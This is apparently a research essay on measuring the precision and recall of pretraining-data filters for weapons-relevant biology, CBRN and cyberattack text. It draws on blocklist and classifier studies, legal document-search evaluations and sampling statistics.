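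There is also reason to think 11% is too low. According to EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a model trained on text filtered at the 0.5 threshold kept more proxy knowledge than models trained with stricter filters. Some documents scoring below 0.5 must therefore be informative.

Probably about one in nine flagged web documents was a proxy document. At that rate, the blocklist alone would have deleted about 3.9 million proxy documents and 30.6 million harmless ones.

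Proxy documents are only close to weapons work, so the share that is hazardous in the ordinary sense is presumably much smaller. Even the documents the classifier scored highest seem to be fairly weak material. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues report that 80,000 of them from the annealing data taught models less of what WMDP tests than the same amount of text from WMDP's own papers. However, that comparison favours the papers because WMDP's questions were based on them.

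The blocklist flagged 53% of the harmless documents in the WMDP test but only about 7.5% of those on the web, where most pages are about shopping, sport or politics and contain no laboratory terms. Its precision still fell from 58% in the test to 11% on the web because proxy documents are much rarer there.

The formula from the first section gives the same answer. If the blocklist caught nearly all the proxy documents in DCLM, their prevalence would be about 1%. With a recall of 98% and 7.5% of harmless documents flagged:

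precision = 0.98 × 0.01 / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.075 × 0.99) ≈ 12%

The blocklist's precision would differ on another corpus. In the annealing data, which has far more scientific papers, the classifier at 0.5 removed 22% of the flagged documents, about twice the share in the pretraining data. DCLM contains pages already selected for quality, and that selection may well have favoured educational and scientific text. On unselected web pages, I expect the blocklist's precision to be below 11%.

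### The harmless documents it removed

O'Brien and colleagues published 12 of the documents that their filter removed, two chosen at random from each of the six sources in the annealing data. Both stages of the filter had flagged all 12, so each contained at least two listed terms and scored above 0.0105 with the classifier. They are therefore examples of mistakes that remained after the second stage, and the blocklist alone would have removed considerably more documents.

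Four of the 12 have nothing to do with biology:

- **An oil price report.** It says that prices had steadied amid fears that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 would reduce demand.
- **A Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament.** The organizers cancelled the tournament after one day because of the pandemic.
- **A programming question.** The writer wants to stop competitors from working out how a piece of Windows software operates.
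- **A set of English sentences with French translations.** One of them is about centres that monitor drought.

COVID-19 is the obvious link in the first two cases, and the team names non-technical writing about the pandemic as a common source of false positives. They had tried to avoid these by telling Llama to leave out words like "covid" and "pandemic", but evidently enough related terms remained to cause them.

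The match on the programming question is harder to explain, since no biological term stands out in it. The blocklist contains many short abbreviations, some of which may have other meanings in computing. The team does not report which terms matched. The question came from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and the team believes that most of the documents removed from that site were false positives.

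The errors on translations may come from the classifier as much as from the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues note that they trained the classifier only on English text, so its scores for French are unreliable.

The other eight documents are about biology or medicine, but most have little to do with weapons. They include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of lung transplants in mice, an answer about making the antibiotic amoxicillin more effective, and a popular article about deadly viruses. One or two might count as proxy documents under a generous definition.

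Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and taking two from each source gives the smallest sources as much weight as the largest. The vast majority of the removed documents are scientific papers and web pages, so a paper on hepatitis is more typical of what was removed than a basketball article.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and that they did not measure accuracy on the actual pretraining and annealing data because labelling so much text would be difficult. They argue that recall must have been high enough because models trained on the filtered text did much worse on WMDP questions. That is evidence that the filter removed much of the text needed to answer those questions, but it does not show that the filter caught most of the proxy text on the web.

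A random sample of a few hundred flagged documents would have been enough to estimate precision, as with the Apertus matches. Outsiders cannot easily draw such a sample because the team withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

The false positives did not trouble the team much. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say that removing so much harmless text had little effect on most general tests, which persuaded them that filtering too little is the more common problem. (O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have painted too rosy a picture of filtering, but his worry was that attackers can supply the missing knowledge themselves.)

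Their conclusion is plausible for general ability, since a web corpus has plenty of other text about oil and basketball. It is less convincing for medicine. To check whether filtered models still knew ordinary biology, the team used high school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. That is a fair reason, but those are also the subjects where a list of virus names and laboratory terms is likely to remove the largest amount of harmless text.

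## Estimating what a search missed when the corpus has no labels

A random sample of about 400 flagged documents would be enough to estimate the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. Its recall also depends on the proxy documents it missed, which are among 375 million unflagged ones.

If the blocklist found about 3.9 million proxy documents and its 98% recall on WMDP papers also held for web pages, it missed about 80,000 proxy documents, or one in every 4,700 unflagged documents. A sample of 400 unflagged documents would probably contain none of them, whether recall was 98% or 90%, so finding none would be little help in telling which figure was right.

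Reading the flagged documents isn't enough to estimate what a search missed, because a search can return mostly good matches and still miss most of what it was meant to find. Two researchers demonstrated this forty years ago in a study of document searches for a lawsuit.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested full-text search on an archive that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The archive held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 printed pages. The search program, IBM's STAIRS, could combine words with Boolean operators and require them to appear side by side or in the same sentence or paragraph.

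The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries, and the lawyers graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer who had requested it stated in writing that they were satisfied.

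Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole archive would have had to be very large. They instead chose parts of the archive that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, sampled those at random, and gave the samples to the lawyers without saying where they came from. They did this for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

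Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% figure is an upper limit because it doesn't count any relevant documents outside the sampled parts of the archive.

The lawyers were astonished, but they had looked only at the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant. They had no sign that most of the relevant documents were still in the archive.

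The searches missed documents mainly because the documents used different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" and the relevant names, but people who were personally involved tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes simply opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They traced one piece of equipment through five names before running out of time after more than 40 hours of searching.

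The size of the archive made this worse because many single words matched over 10,000 documents, too many to read. The paralegals therefore required documents to contain other words as well, and each added word excluded some relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones.

Two details in Blair (1986), *Full Text Retrieval*, make the result look slightly better. Recall for the vital documents alone was 48%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. The archive also held only selected portions of each document, just over 100,000 pages in total, so some searches may have failed because the matching words were in a part that nobody had entered.

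The 20% recall figure can't be applied to a blocklist like O'Brien and colleagues'. That list's recall should be much higher because it has thousands of terms, any two of them are enough to flag a document, and nobody has to narrow the results to a number that people can read. But it can still miss text that describes a technique without its technical terms. Like the lawyers, a developer who reads only the flagged documents can't tell how much the search missed.

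### Keyword queries and trained ranking

Legal search has since become one of the best-studied cases of trying to find nearly everything on a subject, largely through TREC, a series of public evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Legal Track began in 2006. In 2007, lawyers acted out negotiations over about 50 requests and agreed on a Boolean query for each to search almost seven million scanned documents from the tobacco industry. On average, these queries found at most 22% of the relevant documents, about the same as in the 1985 study, and their precision was 29%.

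An automatic ranking program scores every document for relevance and lists the highest scores first. In 2007, no team's ranking beat the lawyers' queries on average when both returned the same number of documents. In 2008, with broader requests, seven of the ten teams had a ranking with higher recall than the lawyers' queries. Most of these programs ranked the documents in a single pass, without human feedback on which results were relevant.

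Programs that learn from feedback on relevance have done much better. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a test on 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics such as bottled water and the 2000 election recount. Each system submitted one email at a time, and a server immediately indicated whether it was relevant. The organizers supplied a baseline program that used this feedback to choose what to submit next. Each team also had to declare when it thought further searching wasn't worth the effort.

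By that point the baseline program had found about 95% of the relevant emails, while two commercial teams that relied on people to direct the search had found about 74%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keywords, since the manual teams combined their own searches and reading with machine-learning tools. The programs also got correct answers from the server immediately and for free, whereas someone auditing a corpus for weapons-relevant text would have to pay an expert for each answer.

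Trained ranking would still be a good way to look for documents that a blocklist missed. An expert could read down the list of unflagged documents, starting with the highest-ranked. Each hazardous document found would lower the upper bound on recall, as the ones Blair and Maron found did. But there could always be more further down the list, so this method can't show that recall is high.

### Sampling the unflagged documents

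A random sample can. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the flagged documents and draw a random sample from the rest, giving every document the same chance of selection.
2. Have experts label each document in the sample as hazardous or harmless. Mixing in some flagged documents keeps the experts from knowing which kind they are reading.
3. Divide the number of hazardous documents in the sample by the sample size, then multiply by the number of unflagged documents. This estimates how many the search missed.
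4. Divide the number of hazardous documents that the search found by the number found plus the number missed.

Let T be the number of hazardous documents among the flagged ones, N the number of unflagged documents, n the sample size and k the number of hazardous documents in the sample (the hits). Then:

recall ≈ T / (T + N × k / n)

If the sample contains no hits, the formula gives a recall of 100%, which is too optimistic, because a sample can easily miss something rare. The "rule of three" gives a more cautious answer. If a share p of the unflagged documents is hazardous, the chance that n randomly chosen documents include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

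(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If more than 3 in n unflagged documents were hazardous, a sample of n of them would contain at least one hazardous document more than 95% of the time. So if a sample of 10,000 contains none, we can be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 10,000 unflagged documents are hazardous.

For O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, N is about 375 million. The table assumes that T is 3.9 million and that experts label 10,000 unflagged documents, so each hazardous document they find represents about 37,500 missed documents. "Hazardous" here means containing proxy knowledge.

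| Hits in 10,000 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | Recall with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 97% or more |
| 2 | 75,000 | 98% | 94% to almost 100% |
| 10 | 375,000 | 91% | 85% to 96% |
| 100 | 3.75 million | 51% | 46% to 56% |

If the blocklist's recall on the web were as high as on WMDP papers, the expected number of hits would be about two. A sample of this size could not distinguish 98% recall from 96%, but it would easily distinguish either from 51%.

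An expert might need only about 83 hours to label all 10,000 documents, at an average of half a minute each, because most web pages are plainly about something else. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a sample of unflagged documents labelled for weapons-relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label only flagged web documents. Labelling some unflagged ones too would have given at least a rough first estimate of what was missed.

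T is also an estimate, so it needs checking. If the blocklist's precision were 7% instead of 11%, T would be about 2.4 million, and recall with ten hits would be 87% rather than 91%.

### Rare targets need very large samples

These figures look manageable because proxy documents are fairly common. Text that would help someone build a weapon must be much rarer. Suppose only one in a thousand of the 3.9 million proxy documents is hazardous in this stricter sense, so the blocklist found 3,900. A clean sample of 10,000 would still be consistent with as many as 112,500 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 3%. Showing that recall was at least 97% would take a clean sample of ten million.

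*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes this problem in a far smaller corpus, 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron. For a topic about a type of commodity deal, 562,971 of the messages were in no team's submission. The organizers sampled 1,927 of these, so each sampled message represented about 292.

The estimated total was 1,524 relevant messages, with a 95% range of 949 to 2,099. The best team, from the University of Waterloo, had an estimated recall of 78%, with a range of 48% to 100%. The margin on the total, about 575 messages either way, is almost exactly what a single relevant message among the 1,927 would produce, so one email may account for most of the relevant messages that Waterloo appeared to miss.

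Experts can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among documents with exactly one listed term, which fell just short of the blocklist's threshold for removal. Suppose there were 35 million of these and 340 million documents with no listed term, and that experts read 5,000 from each group. They would learn much more about the documents with one term. But even if all 5,000 documents with no listed term were harmless, up to 204,000 hazardous ones could remain in that group. That is more than the 112,500 that could remain across both groups if experts had instead read a single random sample of 10,000 and found only harmless documents. The group with no listed terms limits confidence in the overall estimate because it is so large, even though misses seem less likely there.

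### Experts disagree

So far I have assumed that experts label every document correctly, but even a small rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. If an expert wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000 as hazardous, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false hits, and a search that missed nothing will appear to have 91% recall.

The organizers of the Total Recall Track tested how much measured recall depends on who judges relevance. They had three more assessors independently judge 50 of the emails for each topic, then recalculated recall using the new judgements. The baseline program's recall was 95% by the original labels, 70% to 73% by the labels of any one new assessor, and 88% when an email counted as relevant only if at least two of the three agreed. Grossman and colleagues point out that if only 70% of the documents an assessor marks as relevant really are, even a perfect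 search will seem to have a recall of 70%.

In the 2009 Legal Track, teams could appeal against a label to the lawyer in charge of the topic. Every team that appealed won more than 70% of its cases. This shows that many first labels were wrong, but it is not the overall error rate, because the teams chose which labels to contest. One assessor marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the others, possibly because he or she was looking for all seven topics at once. Hedin and colleagues discarded that batch. They also note that their published ranges account only for chance variation in sampling, not for labelling errors.

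False alarms take fairly little work to correct, because the first expert should mark few documents in a sample of unflagged text as hazardous, and two more experts can reread each of those. Hazardous documents that the first expert misses are harder to recover, but mixing some known hazardous documents into the sample would at least show how often the expert misses them.

Two reviewers can disagree about a document without either being wrong. A paper on how a virus adapts to a new host might look like ordinary vaccine research to one biologist and a hazard to another. Recall can change a great deal depending on how strictly relevance is defined. In the lawsuit, it was 20% for all relevant documents and 48% for the vital ones. It would therefore make sense to grade documents by how dangerous they are and report recall for each grade, although the most dangerous grade would have the fewest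 documents and the widest margin of error.

### Labels from a language model

A language model could label a million documents for much less than experts would charge for ten thousand, but its false alarms matter just as much. If it wrongly marked one harmless document in 100 as relevant, a search that missed nothing would appear to have a recall of 51%.

The error rate could easily be higher than that. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document search, used a language model to reject unsuitable information and illogical questions in finance, patents and law. Eight researchers checked 480 of the model's decisions, half of them rejections. They agreed with 57.5% of the rejections of information and 50.8% of the rejections of questions. They would also have rejected 7% of the information and 10% of the questions that the model accepted.

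The framework reports recall of 90% and 84% for the model, but these figures apply only to a sample with equal numbers of rejections and acceptances. If the model accepted most items in practice, its true recall was lower, because the sample underrepresents accepted items and therefore the faults the model missed. Judging test questions is also a different task from recognizing hazardous biology, so these rates are only a warning about how far a model's labels can differ from people's.

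A language model is better used to choose which documents the experts read. Suppose a model labels a random million unflagged documents and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones. The experts read only the marked documents, which still number about 10,000. But if the blocklist's recall is 98%, the million documents include about 212 proxy documents, compared with about two in a random sample of 10,000. If the model recognized most of them, the estimate would be far more precise for the same expert time.

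The model would miss some proxy documents too. If it missed one in ten at random, the estimate of what the blocklist missed would be 10% too low, which would barely change the estimated recall. A bigger problem is that the model and the blocklist could miss the same documents. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B both proposed the blocklist's terms and labelled the web pages. Both could miss a page that explains a laboratory method in everyday words, and a sample screened only by Llama would then overstate the blocklist's recall.

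## Anthropic's comparison of a named-entity list with trained classifiers

Anthropic also lacked labelled documents when it looked for weapons text in its own pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of finding text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including a term list. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compared what each had learned.

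Every method gives each document a score, and the filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

| Method | Basis of the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges the document against written rules | Very high |
| Holdout loss | A model steeped in hazardous text predicts the document better than an ordinary model does | Very high |
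| Fine-tuned classifier | A small model, trained on labelled examples, judges the document | Much lower |
| FastText | Words and pairs of neighbouring words, with learned weights | Orders of magnitude lower again |
| Named-entity list | Density of listed names | Lowest |

FastText is the classifier most similar to a term list. It also uses only the words in a document, but it learns from examples how much weight to give each one, and words typical of harmless text can lower a document's score.

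### Density instead of a count

A named entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a substance, an organism or an organization. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of CBRN-related names that they thought needed extra caution. They scored each document by how many of these names it contains relative to its length. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues flags any document with two listed terms, regardless of length.

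The table compares the two rules on four invented documents, with a density threshold of 5 mentions per 1,000 words. Each mention in a document is of a different name.

| Document | Words | Mentions | Two-term rule | Mentions per 1,000 words | Density rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the 20th century | 50,000 | 10 | Flagged | 0.2 | Not flagged |
| Forum post about one agent | 150 | 1 | Not flagged | 6.7 | Flagged |
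| Technical review of several agents | 6,000 | 60 | Flagged | 10 | Flagged |
| News report on a weapons treaty | 400 | 4 | Flagged | 10 | Flagged |

Density corrects the two-term rule's bias towards long documents, but it doesn't distinguish the treaty report from the technical review, because both have the same density. A high density suggests that a document is largely about weapons, which is also true of many harmless documents.

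Density can also miss a short hazardous passage in a long document. A book of 100,000 words with 30 mentions, all in one chapter, has a density of only 0.3 per 1,000 words. A program could avoid this by scoring each stretch of 1,000 words separately and keeping the highest score. Chen and colleagues don't say whether theirs did this, or whether it counted repeated mentions of the same name.

Developers had previously used density rules to remove pornography. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes discarding web documents from a multilingual training corpus if flagged words made up too large a share of the text. One target was pages stuffed with sexual keywords to attract search engines. A density rule suits such pages because they repeat the same words, but it could miss a technical document that names a substance once and then calls it "the compound" for ten pages.

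### The scores on synthetic documents

To compare the methods, the team needed documents known to be hazardous or harmless, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. A version of Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the hazardous ones by answering questions from WMDP.

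They reported the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two figures than the ordinary average is. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98% on WMDP papers and their rewrites. The ordinary average of these is 0.78, but F1 is 0.73. Flagging every document in that test would have given an F1 of 0.60.

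The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Holdout loss and FastText did worse. The team didn't score the entity list because they had designed it to catch only part of the hazardous text. The text it missed would have lowered its F1 even if it never made a false match. For example, a list with perfect precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 0.33. They could still have reported only its precision, which would have shown how much harmless text it was likely to remove.

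F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. Suppose the fine-tuned classifier had 94% precision and 94% recall on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.24 on a corpus where 1% of documents are hazardous, and 0.03 on one where 0.1% are.

The test was also easy for term lists because all the harmless documents were answers to science questions, with no treaty reports, war histories or safety sheets among them. WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the test left out two of the four kinds of weapon the filter was meant to cover.

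### What the list added to the classifier

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team built their filters around the small fine-tuned classifier. They tried it alone, with the entity list, and with the prompted classifier as a second step.

The list worked in parallel with the classifier, and either could flag a document for removal. So the list can't reduce recall, as it can in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter. It can flag hazardous documents that the classifier missed, but also harmless ones.

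Chen and colleagues expected excessive filtering to do the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology, so they plotted each filter's effect on WMDP scores against its effect on MMLU's questions in those subjects, at several thresholds. Adding the named-entity list did not consistently improve this trade-off. They suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the hazardous text containing the listed names.

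That is plausible, because a good classifier leaves few hazardous documents for a list to add. If the classifier catches 90% of the hazardous documents, the list catches 30%, and their errors are independent, the list adds only three percentage points of recall. It adds even less if the two tend to catch the same documents.

There are at least two other explanations. The list may have flagged many harmless documents that the classifier did not, which would cancel out any benefit. Or it may have caught hazardous text on subjects that WMDP does not cover, such as nuclear weapons, so the scores would not reflect the benefit. The team could have distinguished these cases by counting the documents that only the list flagged and reading a sample, but they report no such count.

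A modest benefit could also have gone undetected. The published WMDP accuracies have a margin of ±0.4 percentage points. If that is a standard error, two filters would need to differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance. The best filter's effect was only 2.9 points.

The result applies only to a list added to a trained classifier. The team reports no model trained on text filtered by the list alone, so the study doesn't show how well the list, the method that takes the least compute, works without a classifier.

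### The top-ranked method failed on real documents

The prompted classifier had the best score on the synthetic documents, but adding it as a second step made the filter worse. The combined filter did not lower WMDP performance. The filtered model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one, though the small increase may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and a written description of what counts as harmful may miss distinctions that a model can learn from labelled examples. Both seem reasonable. On the first, Claude's answers to exam questions are short, tidy and about one thing, while a web page may have a relevant paragraph between a menu and a comment thread.

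A third possible reason is that WMDP's questions test proxy knowledge, much of which appears in ordinary scientific text. The prompted classifier may have correctly kept such text because it was not harmful under the written rules, even though the text helps a model answer WMDP questions. The study can't rule this out because it does not report which documents the second step kept.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem with a tool that monitors conversations with Claude for signs of nuclear weapons work. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the tool caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in a synthetic test and flagged none of the benign ones. In real use, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, though Anthropic says it still worked well overall.

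The synthetic test had too few benign prompts to show that false alarms would be rare. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, and all the errors were concerning prompts that were missed, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. If the "hundreds" of prompts in the test numbered 300, only about 80 were benign. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms among 80 benign prompts is consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. That rate would produce a great many false alarms in real conversations, very few of which concern nuclear weapons.

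Chen and colleagues read samples of the real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched the kind of text they wanted to remove. They don't say how many they read, and they report no check of the unflagged documents.

### Two thirds of the score remained

The team chose to use only the fine-tuned classifier. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

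Since blind guessing gets 25% of the questions right, they measured the change in the part of the score above 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filter removed a third of the above-chance score, which the post's summary reports as a 33% reduction. If the ±0.4 margins are standard errors, the reduction is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

If a model guesses at random whenever it has not learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%. The unfiltered model, which the team describes only as medium-sized, had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Some of the filtered model's 7.7% may have come from favouring the longest answer rather than from knowledge.

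At the selected threshold, the team found that filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code. Results for mathematics were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's study and O'Brien and colleagues' as evidence that filtering can significantly reduce what models know about biological risks. They contrast these studies with OpenAI's filter for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, which a later test found ineffective, and suspect that implementation details matter. Anthropic's one-third reduction is a real effect, but I would place it between OpenAI's result and the stronger one from O'Brien and colleagues.

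Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is less favorable to filtering, calling it "a blunt instrument", mainly because each filtered corpus produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer who also wanted a version for vetted virologists would have to train a second model. The post describes an experimental alternative that confines knowledge of each sensitive subject to a removable part of a single model. This method still requires sorting the training documents by subject, so it doesn't remove the need to search the corpus.

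### A search that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic has not published the corpus, so nobody outside the company can rerun the search or sample what it missed. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on the biology blocklist, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their pretraining methods private because of competition and copyright risks.

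Chen and colleagues also leave out the entity list, its length and the share of documents each filter removed. Casper and colleagues say developers' results are hard to compare partly because figures like these, and the computing power spent on filtering, go unreported. There may be a good case for withholding the list, since a collection of names that call for caution could itself be sensitive. Publishing how many documents the list flagged, and how many of those the classifier also flagged, seems less risky.

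Researchers could get those two numbers for an open corpus. They would need to compile their own list, score the documents in DCLM by density, and run a trained classifier on the same documents. An expert could then read a sample of the documents that only the list flagged.

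## Finding cyberattack knowledge in code and web text

Anthropic's filter did not cover cyberattack text, which is harder to search for. A biology list can rely on virus names, which seldom appear in recipes or football reports. The words typical of writing about cyberattacks appear in all kinds of text:

| Word | In everyday text | In ordinary programming | In security |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploit | To treat workers unfairly | To make use of, as in "exploit the sorted order" | Code that takes advantage of a flaw |
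| payload | What a truck or rocket carries | The data inside a message | The harmful part of an attack |
| injection | A vaccination | Dependency injection, a common way to organize a program | A family of attacks |
| shell | Part of an egg | The program that runs typed commands | Access to a machine's command line |

A rule that requires several of these words in one document would not flag the vaccination clinic or the haulage firm, but it would still flag a guide to building an online shop, which may well mention payloads, a shell and dependency injection.

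Attackers and defenders also share a vocabulary. A company's report on a break-in, a course for a security certificate and a guide for criminals can use nearly all the same technical terms. They differ in whether they give enough detail to repeat the attack, which a word count doesn't measure. Li and colleagues, who wrote the WMDP questions, think most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

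Hazardous code may contain hardly any words that reveal its purpose, because a program consists largely of standard commands, numbers, and names that the programmer made up. A program that copies files to another computer could be a backup tool or part of a theft, and the code might look almost the same in both cases. Any explanation of its purpose may be in a separate file, which a corpus can store as a separate document.

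### Vulnerability numbers

The identifiers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue of publicly disclosed software flaws are almost unambiguous search terms. Each consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, is CVE-2014-0160. An exact-match search finds these identifiers reliably, and with a suffix array, one lookup for "CVE-2014-" counts every mention of a flaw numbered in that year.

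Most matches are probably harmless notices, such as security bulletins and lists of fixes in software updates. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), from the security company Trend Micro, describes a collection of security text that includes 559,054 vulnerability entries, which average 175 tokens, or about a paragraph. The paper notes that CVE descriptions often don't state how an attacker would reach the flaw or what access they would need. Attackers learn little from such notices, though administrators can use them to see when an update is needed.

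A search for CVE numbers would also miss a lot of attack text. A tutorial on a general method doesn't have to mention any particular flaw, and text written before a flaw has a number can't include that number. Nobody appears to have measured the recall or precision of a CVE search for attack text in a pretraining corpus.

### How Li and colleagues collected cyber text

To build WMDP's collection of hazardous cyber text, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for about 20 phrases. Some are specific to attacks, but others are ambiguous. For example, "dynamic analysis" is also a routine way to test software and a branch of structural engineering, and "JTAG" is a standard interface for testing circuit boards.

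The team used keywords to find candidate passages, then had Mixtral, an open language model, rate each one from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content on attacks. They kept passages that scored 9 or more. The team instructed Mixtral to count a passage only if it contained enough detail to carry out an attack, which ruled out textbooks and lists of resources that merely discuss attacks. A keyword search can't make that distinction.

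Li and colleagues don't report how many passages they collected, or the recall or precision of either step. The share of candidates that Mixtral rejected would have given a rough estimate of the keywords' precision.

They collected the harmless passages with a separate search for six ordinary computing topics, including databases, operating systems and web development. This makes the two collections a poor test for a cyber term list, for two reasons:

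- **Recall would look too high.** Every hazardous passage came from a keyword search, so a list with similar keywords should find most of them. Passages that describe attacks in other words never entered the collection.
- **Precision would look too high.** Few passages about databases or web development discuss security, so the test would hardly penalize a list that flags every defender's report.

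The passages that Mixtral rejected would have made a better set of harmless examples, because they came from the same keyword search but lacked the detail needed for an attack.

The cyber collection also seems to cover its questions less well than the biology one. *SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning, checked whether any word of seven or more characters in the correct answer to each WMDP question appeared in the matching hazardous collection. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. Both figures include many coincidental matches, where the collection contains the word but not the knowledge.

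The contrast is partly an artefact, because the biology collection is so large that almost any long biological word will appear in it. Cyber answers may also be short numbers or commands, which the check ignores. Still, *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the collections. Removing every document that resembles the cyber passages might therefore leave much of the tested knowledge in a corpus.

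Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment suggests that a broad removal could take away knowledge defenders need. They used the biology and cyber collections to make Yi-34B, an open model, forget hazardous knowledge. Its score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 84% to 46%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 73% to 69%. Its virology score also halved, so the problem isn't unique to cybersecurity. Part of the damage may come from the method, which used general Wikipedia text to show the model what to keep.

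### Security text in FineWeb

Two teams have used classifiers instead of term lists to extract security text from FineWeb. Both wanted to train models that are good at security, so they looked for any text on the subject, harmless or not.

Yu and colleagues started with 674,848 security texts from sources such as company websites, Wikipedia and their own threat analysts. They cleaned these with most of C4's rules but left out one that drops any page with a curly bracket. Many programming languages use curly brackets, so that rule removes a lot of code. (It also means that an audit of C4 would find few programs of any kind, hazardous or harmless.)

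They then trained TinyBERT, a very small language model, to distinguish these texts from random FineWeb pages, and used it to score every document in FineWeb from 0 to 1. To choose a threshold, they grouped the documents by score, drew 50 from each group and had GPT-4o judge whether each was about cybersecurity. More than 60% of the sampled documents with higher scores were about cybersecurity, but fewer than half of those scoring below 0.003 were, so they set the threshold at 0.003.

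*RedSage* (2026) describes a similar search with a larger model, ModernBERT-base. The model's training data came from an existing set of 9.27 million texts from Reddit, StackExchange and arXiv, each labeled as about cybersecurity or not.

| | *Primus* | *RedSage* |
|---|---|---|
| Documents found in FineWeb | 20.3 million | About 125 million |
| Tokens | 15.3 billion | 89.8 billion |
| Documents in the final collection | 3.4 million | About 13 million |
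| Tokens in the final collection | 2.6 billion | 11.7 billion |

The final collections are much smaller mainly because FineWeb contains many copies of the same pages. Its makers removed duplicates within each release of Common Crawl but not between releases. In *Primus*, five of every six documents found were duplicates.

The only published measure of precision for *Primus* is GPT-4o's judgement of the samples. With 50 documents per group, each percentage is uncertain by up to 14 points either way. Nine in ten documents scored below 0.9, so the percentage for the highest-scoring group applies to only a small part of the collection. Probably somewhat more than half of the documents are about cybersecurity. The share that would help an attacker must be far lower, since even the texts used to train the classifier included product descriptions and company profiles.

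Yu and colleagues give no recall figure for *Primus*, but *RedSage*'s search suggests that they missed many security documents. If only half of *RedSage*'s 125 million documents are really about security, FineWeb contains at least 62 million such documents, and *Primus* found at most a third of them. This assumes that both teams searched much the same version of FineWeb. A better estimate would come from having an expert pick out the security documents in a random sample of *RedSage*'s results and checking how many of them *Primus* also found.

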